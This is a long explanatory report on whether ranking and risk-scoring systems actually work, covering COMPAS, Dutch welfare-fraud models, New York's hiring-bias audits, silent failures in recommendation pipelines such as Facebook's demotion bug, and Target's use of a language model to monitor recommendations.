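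Lay people match risk algorithms in fewer settings than the headlines suggested. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, 64 percent for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. But the original volunteers had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and about half of the defendants had reoffended. On three other datasets, in which reoffending was rarer, the algorithms did better than people. One group of volunteers got fuller descriptions of the offenders and no feedback. The half of the offenders they rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and 74 percent for the LSI-R, a standard risk tool.

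The percentage of correct predictions can also make a weak model look better than it is. In ProPublica's file, 45.1 percent of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a mistake with a cut-off date had left too many reoffenders in the file, and that the true rate was 36.2 percent. The error had been in this much-studied public file for three years. Correcting it barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS, but raises the accuracy of predicting that nobody will reoffend to 64 percent, almost level with COMPAS. COMPAS still has some use, because its AUC is well above chance and a blanket prediction cannot rank anyone. But the 65 percent figure, which both sides quoted, is a poor measure of how well the tool ranks people.

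Neither side could settle whether the installed software also calculated the scores correctly. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, call the focus on fairness "misplaced" for this reason. They tried to reconstruct part of the formula and found that scores did not appear to fall with age in a straight line, although the maker's documentation implied that they did. They also found many people with long criminal records and low scores. Those scores might reflect typing errors, faulty calculations or a correct calculation that gives little weight to criminal history. Outsiders cannot tell which because the formula is secret. In the Netherlands, the equivalent check on OxRec required access to the code.

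COMPAS therefore ranks people better than chance, but no better than a very short rule. That is a fairly important capability problem for a court that paid for COMPAS, though a much milder one than a random ranking would be.

### Two Dutch cities and their welfare scores

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the rules. The model used 315 inputs to give each of about 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1, then ranked them. Those in the top tenth could be investigated, and the city investigated about 1,000 people a year on this basis. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, obtained the code, the model and, because of a mistake by the city, the training data. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe what they found in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

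The journalists mainly tested for bias. They took the real records, changed one characteristic at a time and compared the scores. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group, and people who struggled with Dutch were more than twice as likely as those who spoke it well. The journalists did not have the labels showing who had broken the rules, so they could not tell who was wrongly flagged more often.

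Rotterdam had checked whether the ranking worked, and according to its internal documents, the model was 50 percent better than random selection. The model's ROC curve was only slightly above the diagonal line that a random model would follow. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell told the journalists that this was "essentially random guessing".

The two descriptions don't quite match. When the city investigated recipients at random, about 21 percent had broken a rule. If "50 percent better" refers to this hit rate, the model would find about 315 rule-breakers in 1,000 investigations, and random selection would find 210. A perfect ranking would find 1,000, since roughly 6,300 of the 30,000 recipients had broken a rule. On this reading, the model was useful to the city because it beat guessing. But more than two-thirds of the people it selected had broken no rule, and they faced investigations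 that sometimes included home visits in which officials counted toothbrushes.

While looking for discrimination, the journalists found some faults that made the model inaccurate as well as unfair. Age had by far the most influence on the score, and young people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED article, adds that the software turned any comment by a caseworker into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. A note that someone was eager to succeed therefore had the same effect as a note that they were not.

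Rotterdam had measured its model's performance, knew it was weak, and kept using the model. The city changed the model's inputs four times, and it told the journalists that it had suspended the model after finding bias that it could not remove. WIRED reports that the suspension followed a critical external ethics review. Neither the city nor WIRED gives poor accuracy as the reason.

Amsterdam tried to do better with a model for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city tested the first version for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as others. The city reweighted the training data until most of that difference disappeared. It had also set performance goals: fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and better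 results than human caseworkers.

Amsterdam then ran a three-month pilot in 2023 and measured both the model's bias and its performance. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. Investigations increased, but the chance that one was justified hardly changed. The city shelved the model that November. Few ranking models have had so much work done on their fairness, and Amsterdam still found out that this one failed at its task.

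### What a bias audit measures

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 30 women and 70 men:

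- selection rate for women: 30/200 = 0.15
- selection rate for men: 70/300 = 0.233
- impact ratio for women: 0.15/0.233 = 0.64

Auditors do the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. If a tool scores people rather than selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no pass mark, but many people apply the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

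The calculation includes nothing about whether the selected people can do the job. Suppose that 100 of the 500 applicants are suitable, 30 of the women and 70 of the men. Four different tools each select 100 people:

| Tool | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women | Suitable people among the 100 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects every suitable person | 30 | 70 | 0.64 | 100 |
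| Selects the best 20% of each group | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 90 |
| Selects 20% of each group at random | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Selects only unsuitable people, 20% of each group | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 0 |

Three of these tools look perfectly fair, but they find 90, 20 and 0 suitable people. The only tool that scores below 0.8 makes no mistakes. The audit may still be right to flag it, because in real life nobody has a perfect list of suitable people, and the records that list more men as suitable may come from biased managers.

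A tool that picks 100 of the 500 applicants at random will select 40 women on average, but the number will vary from round to round. In about one round out of five, one sex's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's. With 2,000 women, 3,000 men and 1,000 places, that would happen less than once in a thousand rounds. A random ranker looks fairer the more people it processes, so an audit is least likely to raise suspicion about it at a large employer.

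Local Law 144 has had trouble achieving even its limited aim. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces it. The city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Do hiring rules require proof that a tool works?

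US federal guidelines on employee selection, adopted in 1978, address validity, meaning evidence that a test or other selection procedure is related to job performance. They encourage employers to produce this evidence but require it only if the procedure has an adverse impact on some group. An employer using a random ranker with an impact ratio of 1.0 would therefore never have to show that the ranker can find good employees.

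Under these guidelines, a low impact ratio can also prompt a check on whether the tool works. An employer whose tool selects women at 64 percent of the rate for men has to defend it, and the main defence is evidence that the tool predicts performance.

Raji and colleagues report that audits of hiring tools focus mainly on satisfying the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether the product was validated.

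The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes systems for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, though it sets no minimum figure, and providers must declare that level in the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. To declare accuracy, a provider would at least have to measure it, which neither Local Law 144 nor the federal guidelines require for a tool with balanced selection rates.

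### Did attention to bias displace the check?

Before attention turned to bias in the risk scores used by US courts, checks on whether the ranking worked were mostly not happening or likely, so there was little for that attention to displace. ProPublica reported that New York State began piloting COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012. Wisconsin introduced it statewide in 2012 and had not completed a validation study by 2016. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Desmarais and Singh found that most had been examined in only one or two US studies, often by the people who developed them.

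Studies of racial bias were even scarcer. Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of them in the US, and New York's evaluation measured accuracy but not differences by race. Before 2016, the people responsible for these tools were neglecting both whether they worked and whether they were biased. OxRec also lacked software tests before the dispute about ethnic profiling began.

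Hospitals provide the clearest evidence against a general rule that checking for bias crowds out checking for accuracy. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65 percent of which used AI or other predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61 percent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show how thorough the evaluations were. But if concern about bias were displacing accuracy checks in hospitals, accuracy checks would probably not be 17 points more common than bias checks.

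Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they belonged to larger systems, had higher operating margins or had built their own models. This suggests whether a hospital tests its models depends more on money and expertise than on which flaw is in the news. Medicine also has a tradition of testing. Raji and colleagues think AI failures are most visible in health care partly because the field already had rigorous ways of evaluating products. Recruitment has no regulator comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidance they name as an exception to the functionality assumption.

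Investigations of bias have also produced much of the evidence about how well these models work. Dressel and Farid, Rudin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Barenstein all used data that ProPublica had obtained to examine both bias and accuracy. An investigation of discrimination made Rotterdam's performance figures public. Lighthouse Reports also obtained the "fraudescorekaart", a spreadsheet-based fraud score that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities had used over two decades. Access to the calculation made it possible to check the score for both accuracy and bias, and its report *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* calls the score "random and prejudiced".

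Authorities sometimes stop using a system solely because it works poorly, if someone shows them a clear enough defect. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard stopped using its welfare-fraud algorithm in 2021 after the research organisation TNO concluded that the algorithm gave different results for the same input and that its compliance with transparency rules was hard to check, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament.

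These cases suggest that when people looked for bias, mostly nobody had been checking accuracy anyway. None of the cases involved cancelling a planned accuracy test to study fairness. There is better evidence that concern about bias drew attention away from accuracy results people already had. ProPublica's readers had the accuracy figures but argued about race, Fortune gave Amazon's random results one sentence, and Rotterdam kept using a ranking it knew was weak until bias made it untenable.

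Local Law 144 could still lead employers to replace validity studies with bias audits. It requires a yearly bias audit by an outside auditor, with published results, but no similar check of validity. A personnel department with money for one study a year will commission the one the law requires. A survey like the one of hospitals could establish whether employers have cut back on validation since 2023.

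## How do feeds, shops and advertising systems lose ranking quality unnoticed?

Poor rankings in feeds, shops and advertising systems often go unnoticed because many faults are gradual or affect only a small part of the product, and a company's daily totals also go up and down for other reasons. This happens even though feedback is quick: an online shop can see within minutes whether a customer clicked the product at the top of the page. Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, gives recommendation as the standard example of a task with such quick feedback.

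Much of a ranking system lies outside the model. Scheduled jobs compute features and store them in tables. When a user arrives, the live software looks up those features, the model scores the candidates, and further rules adjust the order. Any of these steps can break while the rest keep working.

### A table that stops updating

Suppose an app store ranks apps partly by how many people installed each one in the past 30 days. A nightly job counts the installs and writes the counts to a table. When a user opens the store, the software looks up each candidate app by its identifier and attaches the count, an operation called a join. One night in January the job stops running, perhaps because an engineer renamed a file it reads. The table is still there, so the lookups succeed and the model gets a plausible number for every app that existed in January. In June the store is still ranking apps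 partly by their install counts from January, and newer apps have no count.

Rule 10 of Zinkevich's guide, "Watch for silent failures", describes this kind of fault. He thinks it is more common in machine learning than in other software because the system adjusts and its performance decays slowly. For example, as the old counts become worse at predicting installs, retraining the model on recent data shifts weight to other features such as ratings, which limits the damage but also makes it harder to see.

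In the Google Play case, refreshing a table six months out of date raised the install rate by 2 percent, so the store had been getting about 98 installs for every 100 it could have had (100/1.02). If the loss built up evenly over 26 weeks, it grew by less than 0.08 percent a week, too little to notice on a chart of daily installs. Refreshing the table revealed the size of the loss. Zinkevich adds that refreshing a table that is months out of date sometimes improves performance more than any other launch that quarter.

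Two common checks often miss a stale table. Many teams measure a retrained model's AUC on held-out data before releasing it, but the held-out records contain the same old counts, so this week's AUC looks much like last week's. Teams also run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. If both versions use the same stale table, both rank worse, and the comparison looks normal.

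Models also go out of date, at different speeds. Zinkevich writes that failing to update Google Play's search model can do harm in under a month, whereas some Google Plus models could go much longer without an update because they did not use the identifiers of individual posts. He advises teams to measure how much quality they lose with a model that is a day, a week or a quarter old. He also wants every feature to have a named owner, since a table whose maintainer has left the company can stop updating without anyone knowing that it matters.

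### A feature that goes missing

A feature's coverage is the share of items that have a value for it. In Zinkevich's example, a code change cuts coverage from 90 to 60 percent, so a third of the items that had a value lose it.

The effect depends on what the software puts in the gap. Suppose a shop ranks headphones by this formula:

score = popularity + 0.4 × average rating

Headphone model A has a popularity of 1.0 and a rating of 4.5, so it scores 2.8. Model B, with 1.2 and 3.5, scores 2.6, and model C, with 0.9 and 3.0, scores 2.1. If A's rating goes missing and the software fills in a zero, A's score drops to 1.0 and it falls from first place to last. All three scores are still valid numbers. A shopper sees a page full of headphones and has no reason to think that a better pair should be at the top. The manufacturer of A may notice that sales have fallen but could blame the price or a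 competitor.

An item can effectively drop out of the ranking when its stored data is missing. *Memory Layer* (2026), a paper on large recommendation systems, describes a design that stores a numerical summary of each item in advance so that the model can score it quickly. If an item has no stored summary, one fallback is to give it a fixed negative score, which leaves it effectively unranked. According to the paper, missing or outdated features for certain types of item are hard to detect before a model goes live.

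A fall in coverage can also look like a change in the outside world. If the average rating on a dashboard drops, customers may have become harder to please, or a third of the ratings may have turned into zeros. Huyen says internal errors, such as wrongly filled-in missing values, cause a large share of the apparent shifts that teams see. The technical chief of a monitoring company told her that human error caused 80 percent of the shifts his service caught. That is one vendor's guess, but it is a good reason to check the pipeline before concluding that customers have changed.

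### Inputs that differ between training and use

Engineers usually train a model on stored records and then run it on live data, often with different code. Training-serving skew occurs when the pipeline makes the live inputs differ from the training inputs. Tests before launch can miss it because they use the same inputs as training, on which the model may be excellent. OxRec had a related weakness, since the researchers validated it in their own software and the probation service ran it in another program.

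*How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes how the advertising team at the delivery company DoorDash added more than 40 features to a model that ranks restaurant advertisements. On stored data, the new model's AUC was 2.1 percent better than the current model's. In a later shadow test, where the new model scored live traffic without affecting what customers saw, its AUC was 1.8 percent worse than the current model's.

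The team considered three explanations: the live features differed from those used in training, customers' behaviour had changed since the training period, or the live system was unstable. To separate the first two, they rebuilt the features for the same live traffic with the method they had used for training. The AUC rose to 2.05 percent above the baseline, almost exactly the original result, which ruled out a change in behaviour. The team had also seen no obvious outage, so the difference in features was the cause.

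The new features had two problems. The training data paired each advertisement with feature values from the day before, but most values in live use were two or three days old. The live store also overwrote old values when new ones arrived but never deleted any. If a customer no longer had a current value for a feature, the training data left it blank while the live system kept supplying the old one. The team estimated that these leftovers made up between 1 and 46 percent of the values for each of the ten most important new features. They made coverage too high, so a chart that warned only of missing values would not have shown the problem.

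Song and colleagues trained four models on features that were one, two, three and four days old to find the delay that best matched live conditions. Using a better-matched delay shrank the gap between stored and live AUC from 4.3 to 0.76 percent. Closing the rest of the gap would require recording the features that the live system actually used. They think the switch to neural networks made the problem worse. Their earlier models sorted values into ranges, so a slightly wrong number often still fell in the right range, whereas a neural network uses the exact number.

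DoorDash caught the problem before launch, so this was not a silent failure in a deployed model. But if the team had relied only on the stored data, it would have replaced its model with a worse one and recorded an improvement.

Skew can also arise when training records include events that happened after the prediction. Suppose a user opens a video feed at 9:00, clicks a cycling video and watches three more by 9:30. If the software assembles the training record at noon from the user's full history, the record for the 9:00 click will include the three later videos. The model learns that people with several cycling videos in their history click on cycling videos, but at 9:00 this user's history had none. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls this future leakage and describes it as the most harmful kind of skew. It inflates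 the results of tests on stored data, because the test records also include later events.

Recent papers suggest that large companies still struggle with differences between training and live use. *USDB* (2026), which describes a storage system at ByteDance, reports that models there frequently show a clear gain in AUC on stored data but make the product's metrics worse in an A/B test. A main cause is that the record of a user's recent actions differs between training and live use, partly because signals from long videos can arrive hours late. *Memory Layer* measured a gap of 5 to 12 percent between training and live use in normalized entropy, which is a model's prediction error relative to that of always predicting the average rate. The gap shows that live predictions are worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse the ranking is, because a model can get its probabilities wrong and still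 rank items well. Each paper also presents a remedy, which gives its authors some reason to stress the problem.

When a new model does badly in an A/B test, the team may decide it was a poor idea and drop it without discovering the skew. The company then loses the improvement the model would have brought with correct inputs, but no chart shows a fall because the better ranking never went live.

Skew can also go unnoticed when a system has had it from the beginning, because the team takes the lower quality as normal. Zinkevich writes that when YouTube began recording the features its home page used in live ranking and training on those, quality improved significantly and the code became simpler. He says Google teams that measured the consistency of their inputs between training and live ranking were sometimes surprised by the results.

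Recording live features also makes the skew measurable. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, Google's live systems log samples of their inputs, and a validation program matches these with the training records. For example, it can catch differences in a running click count, which depends on when the software reads it. Zinkevich recommends logging at least a small fraction of cases if a team can't log them all. Rankings also affect their own training data, since items that users never see get no clicks, but that happens even when every part of the pipeline works.

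### A large fault in a small part of the total

A sudden, severe fault can also go unnoticed if it affects few enough users. Suppose a shop shows 10 million recommendations a day and customers click 4 percent of them. A defect then halves the click rate on 2 percent of the recommendations, perhaps those in one product category.

| Part of the shop | Impressions a day | Clicks before | Clicks after | Change |
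|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected category | 200,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | −50% |
| Everything else | 9,800,000 | 392,000 | 392,000 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 400,000 | 396,000 | −1% |

If 2% of the shop's clicks are affected and those clicks fall by half, total clicks fall by 1% (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). Over a year the shop would lose nearly 1.5 million clicks.

Whether anyone notices a fall in clicks depends on how much the daily total normally varies. With 400,000 clicks a day, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percent, but weekends, holidays, promotions and the weather also change how people shop. If these bring the standard deviation to 3 percent, a fall of 1 percent is only a third of a standard deviation.

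Averaging over many days helps, but slowly. If the days vary independently, the difference between the averages for the n days before and the n days after the defect has a standard error of 3% × √(2/n). A fall of 1 percent is twice this standard error when n is 72, so the team would need almost five months of data. It would also have to know when the defect began, and nothing else about the shop could change during those months. If the team could predict the effects of weekends and promotions well enough to cut the unexplained variation to 1 percent, eight days on each side would be enough.

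A chart of the affected category alone would make the defect obvious on the first day. But somebody must already have made that chart, and the defect may affect a group nobody thought to chart separately, such as products whose descriptions came from one supplier. Another approach is to judge the recommendations directly, as Nesen and colleagues did at Target, where their monitoring system exposed two defects in live software.

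### A demotion that stops working

The ranking a model produces is often not the final one. Zinkevich advises teams to put a "policy layer" on top of the model, with rules for anything else that should affect the ranking. He would handle spam separately from quality, for instance, because spammers keep changing their methods. The same applies to posts that a company wants to show to fewer people but not delete.

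Suppose a feed halves the score of any post that fact-checkers have flagged. A flagged post with a score of 0.30 drops to 0.15 and appears below ordinary posts with 0.20. If a bug stops the flag from reaching this step, the post stays at 0.30 and appears above them. The model is as accurate as before, and engagement may even go up. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, wherever the company draws the line. A team that watched only engagement could therefore mistake the failure for a small improvement.

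Facebook had a failure of this kind from October 2021 to March 2022. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes it, based on an internal report the outlet obtained. In October, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was distributing posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had found to repeatedly spread misinformation, when it should have suppressed them. Views of these posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide.

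The engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge died down after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. Meanwhile, Facebook's systems also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and even the Russian state media that the company had recently promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" and said it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Facebook classed it as a level-one incident, one step below the most serious level. According to internal documents, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable impact until October 2021.

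Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had found inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect content bad enough to be deleted. In a statement in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta accused The Verge of vastly overstating the problem. It said the bug affected only a very small number of views, because the overwhelming majority of posts are not eligible for demotion, and that fact-checking labels, removals and other demotions had kept working.

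The two accounts can be reconciled. The figure of one half refers to views exposed to a risk rather than views of harmful posts. The 30 percent figure is a peak, and The Verge later clarified that it applied to accounts with a record of repeated misinformation. If such accounts normally got 1 percent of all views, a 30 percent rise would add 0.3 percent to the total. Meta could therefore be right that the total barely moved. But a demotion rule is meant to limit a small class of posts, so its effect on total views is a poor measure of whether it works.

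Nobody outside Meta could check the bug's effects. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) points out that Osborne gave no data, and that the numbers of posts and extra views were not public. Protocol notes that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, to new users. Meta did publish figures on how common various violations were, but a rise in violent posts that quarter could have come from the bug or from the war in Ukraine.

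This failure was only partly silent. The bug was introduced in 2019, and public accounts don't settle whether it had no effect before October 2021 or one too small for anyone to notice. From October 2021 engineers could see that views of flagged posts had risen, but they took about five months to trace and repair the cause. The problem was intermittent, which probably made it harder to trace. Meta's statement that it "quickly applied fixes" can be accurate only if the time is measured from when engineers found the bug.

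According to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026), X fixed a fault in its recommendation algorithm that may have put more posts from accounts users did not follow into their main feeds. The feed normally includes some of these posts, so users who see too many of them can't tell whether the cause is a bug or a deliberate change.

### What broke in one Google pipeline

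Most of these faults have little to do with how a model learns. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They sorted the outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from running a system across many computers, and found that most of these were also not specific to machine learning.

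Huyen reports 96 failures, of which 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning, leaving 36, or 38 percent. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, McGlohon (2021) says 30 percent of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40 percent were inherent to distributed systems. The two summaries may treat outages with mixed causes differently. By either count, machine learning directly caused about a third of the outages.

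Faults outside machine learning can ruin a ranking. Huyen's examples from the review include scheduler errors and data from several sources being joined incorrectly. Faults like these can leave tables stale or features missing. She counts differences between the training and live pipelines as specific to machine learning, although ordinary programming errors often cause them. A ranking team made up only of modelling experts may therefore lack the skills to find the most common faults.

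The review can't show what causes silent failures in particular, because it relies on written accounts of outages, which leave out failures that nobody has found. Faults specific to machine learning could make up a larger share of undiscovered failures than of recorded ones, since Huyen considers them harder to detect.

After finding a fault, engineers still have to decide what to restore. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article on running machine-learning systems, say that the relationship between the program, the model and the data makes this hard. Going back to last week's model won't help if the table it reads is still stale. Repairing the table may not be enough if the model has meanwhile learned to give it little weight, because the model then needs retraining.

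According to McGlohon, when a pipeline has no safeguards, the live system gets bad models or no new ones, its predictions get worse, and users eventually lose trust in it. In a better case, a developer sees a decline on a quality dashboard and corrects it before it affects many users. Underwood (2021) told a conference of reliability engineers that model quality is hard to monitor, and that many incidents are therefore first noticed in public. At Facebook, engineers knew of the failed demotion about five months before the public did.

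## What do organisations monitor after launch, and what does it miss?

After launch, an organisation can monitor whether the software runs, what data goes in, what scores come out, what later happens to the people or items the model ranked, and how the business is doing. A ranking fault may show up in only one of these, and few organisations monitor them all.

### Five layers and a failure that passes each

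Service health is the easiest layer to monitor. Engineers chart response times, error rates and server load, and software alerts them when a value crosses a limit. The app store whose install counts stopped updating in January would still pass these checks in June, because outdated counts don't slow down lookups.

Checks on input data compare incoming values with a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues set out 28 tests based on practice at Google. One of their examples is a rule that an adult's height lies between one and ten feet. They also recommend an alert when a table gets too old, which would catch the stale install counts. But no input check would catch OxRec's swapped formulas, because staff entered the right answers and the software put them into the wrong formula. A change in another team's system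 can also alter what a feature means without producing strange values. If a supplier starts giving delivery times in working days instead of calendar days, a value of 5 still looks normal.

Teams monitor a model's output by charting the average score, the spread of scores and the share above a cut-off. These charts don't show whether each score is attached to the right person. If a hospital's software attached each patient's fall-risk score to the next patient on the list, the charts would not change, because the scores as a group would be the same.

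Outcome monitoring compares predictions with labels as they arrive, and would expose the hospital's mistake once enough patients had fallen. It can still miss a fault that affects only one group. Breck and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy rises by 1 percent worldwide while falling by 50 percent in one country. When they interviewed Google teams, one team realised that it had no way to tell whether its global service predicted poorly in a single country. Outcomes may also be missing for everyone the model ranked low, as with the suitable applicants the employer never interviewed. Labels can take years to arrive. Statistical tests on inputs and scores don't need labels, but they can show only that something has changed, not that the ranking is worse.

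Business results, such as sales or time spent on a site, are closest to what managers care about, but they are also the least directly tied to the model, so many other things affect them. Monitoring them could easily miss Facebook's failed demotions, because the failures may even have raised engagement.

### Staged releases, holdbacks and reference cases

In a staged release, or canary, a new model serves a small share of users while the old one serves the rest. The team raises the share in steps if the results look normal. Breck and colleagues say this catches models that the live software cannot load, for instance because engineers trained them with newer code than the servers run. The team can return to the previous model if something goes wrong, and Breck and colleagues advise practising this before an emergency.

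Many of the 36 Google teams interviewed used canary releases, usually because their release software made it easy. A team without such software said its one attempt was so painful that it would never try another. A canary usually ends within days, too soon to show slow decay. Like an A/B test, it also misses a fault in a table that both the old and new models read.

In a long-term holdback, the company keeps a small random group of users on an older or much simpler ranking for months and tracks how much better the main ranking does. Suppose the shop with 10 million recommendations a day sends 1 percent of its traffic to a plain list of popular products, and the main ranking gets 10 percent more clicks per recommendation than the list. If a defect then reduces the main ranking's clicks by 1 percent, its lead shrinks to about 9 percent. Weekends and promotions affect both groups, so most of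 the remaining noise is random variation in the holdback's roughly 3,600 clicks a day. About three weeks of data on each side of the defect are then enough to detect the drop, instead of the 72 days needed with daily totals. In practice it takes somewhat longer, because clicks by the same person are not independent.

A holdback can also expose a model that was wrong from the start, since such a model would have little or no lead over the simple list. This works only if the two rankings don't depend on the same faulty data. It also gives customers in the holdback a worse shopping experience. When a model ranks people, random selection can provide a similar comparison. Rotterdam could compare its model's results with those of its random investigations. An employer could interview a few applicants from random places in the list to learn whether the model was ranking good people too low.

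Fixed reference cases are stored inputs with known correct answers, which a team runs through the live software regularly. One example is the invented offender who would have exposed OxRec's swap. The correct answers must come from outside the program, such as from a hand calculation. If the team saves the program's own launch-day output as the correct answers, any errors in that output will count as correct. Breck and colleagues warn about a similar problem with tests that compare a partly trained model with saved results from an earlier one, because people end up updating the saved file without asking why the results changed. Reference cases also miss a stale table if their inputs are stored complete, because the software then never reads the table.

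### How much evidence is there that monitoring works?

Naveed and colleagues published their review in November 2026. It draws on 37 academic publications and 57 other sources, 39 of which are websites for monitoring tools. The review divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, multi-step work by AI agents, the servers, and the application and business. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Five layers is a slightly too strict standard for ranking models, most of which have no agent layer to monitor. But most sources cover only one or two layers, usually including the predictions, so it would be hard to use them to trace a bad ranking back to the data table that caused it.

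Of the 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. The review found no formal evaluation in 45 of those 78. Another 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine reported an evaluation in live production.

Tool websites account for much of this gap. Of the 54 non-academic sources that present an approach, 42 have no evaluation and one has a live evaluation. Of the 24 academic ones, 3 have no evaluation and 8 have a live one. Published research on monitoring is therefore better evaluated than the totals suggest, but a company choosing a commercial tool has very little evidence to guide it. One vendor reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, but that figure doesn't show how many faults the product found or missed.

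The review covers published work, which may differ from what companies do. The survey of 36 Google teams is better evidence of actual practice, though it is old and covers only one company. No more than 80 percent of the teams used any one of the 28 tests. The test for training-serving skew was among the least used, although skew had caused problems for many of the teams. Breck and colleagues attribute this partly to the test being hard to build.

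Similarly, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 paper from the US standards agency NIST, concluded from three workshops and 87 papers that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. The paper mainly concerns generative AI and sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A poor ranking would fall under functionality, defined as whether a system *continues* to work as intended. This definition assumes that the system worked at first, but OxRec's installed software had never worked as intended.

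### A language model that checks Target's recommendations

Target's monitoring system, MOSS, checks recommendations directly instead of waiting for sales to fall. By October 2026 it had run for more than six months. Nesen and colleagues report that every four hours, MOSS samples products and collects the live site's recommendations for each one. It sends the product titles to a language model, OpenAI's o3, with a description of what the recommendations are for, such as related items, bundles of products that people buy together, or substitutes. The model scores each recommendation from 1 to 10 and gives a short reason. A score of 3 or lower raises an alert, and the model is then prompted again to classify the failure, for example as a wrong category or a data problem.

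The team compared these scores with human labels for 419 recommendations, 77 of which reviewers had judged poor. The deployed version of MOSS flagged 85, including 45 of the 77. So about half of its alerts were right (precision 0.53), and it found a little over half of the poor recommendations (recall 0.58). Its F1, which combines the two, was 0.556, and its AUC was 0.829. An older method at Target, which compares products by shoppers' behaviour and catalogue categories, did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.533 and an AUC of 0.794.

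Target already had a more accurate version. With its original instructions, the same language model found 58 of the 77 poor recommendations and raised 43 false alarms. The deployed version found 45 and raised 40, so on this test it produced 13 fewer correct alerts and only three fewer false ones. The team chose the new instructions because they produced answers that software could read more reliably and reduced the alerts to a number that reviewers could keep up with. They also cut false alarms among related items, the most common kind in its monitoring. For substitutes, however, the new version found half as many poor recommendations as the old one.

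Alerts can be useful even when they don't meet the benchmark's definition of a poor recommendation. Experts examined 116 alerts from an earlier run with the original instructions and thought 98 were worth acting on, although only 65 met that definition.

For one of the two live defects that MOSS exposed, alerts clustered among rarely viewed products in a few categories. Engineers traced the alerts to an error in the statistics of a step that recommends products based on the behaviour of similar shoppers. The affected products got so little traffic that the error might never have shown up in total clicks.

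The other defect was in bundles. For a children's board book, the site recommended other books from the same series, which scored 9 and 10, but also an adult horror paperback and an adult romance novel, which scored 1. All the bad items came from the backfill, a secondary source the software used to fill the remaining places.

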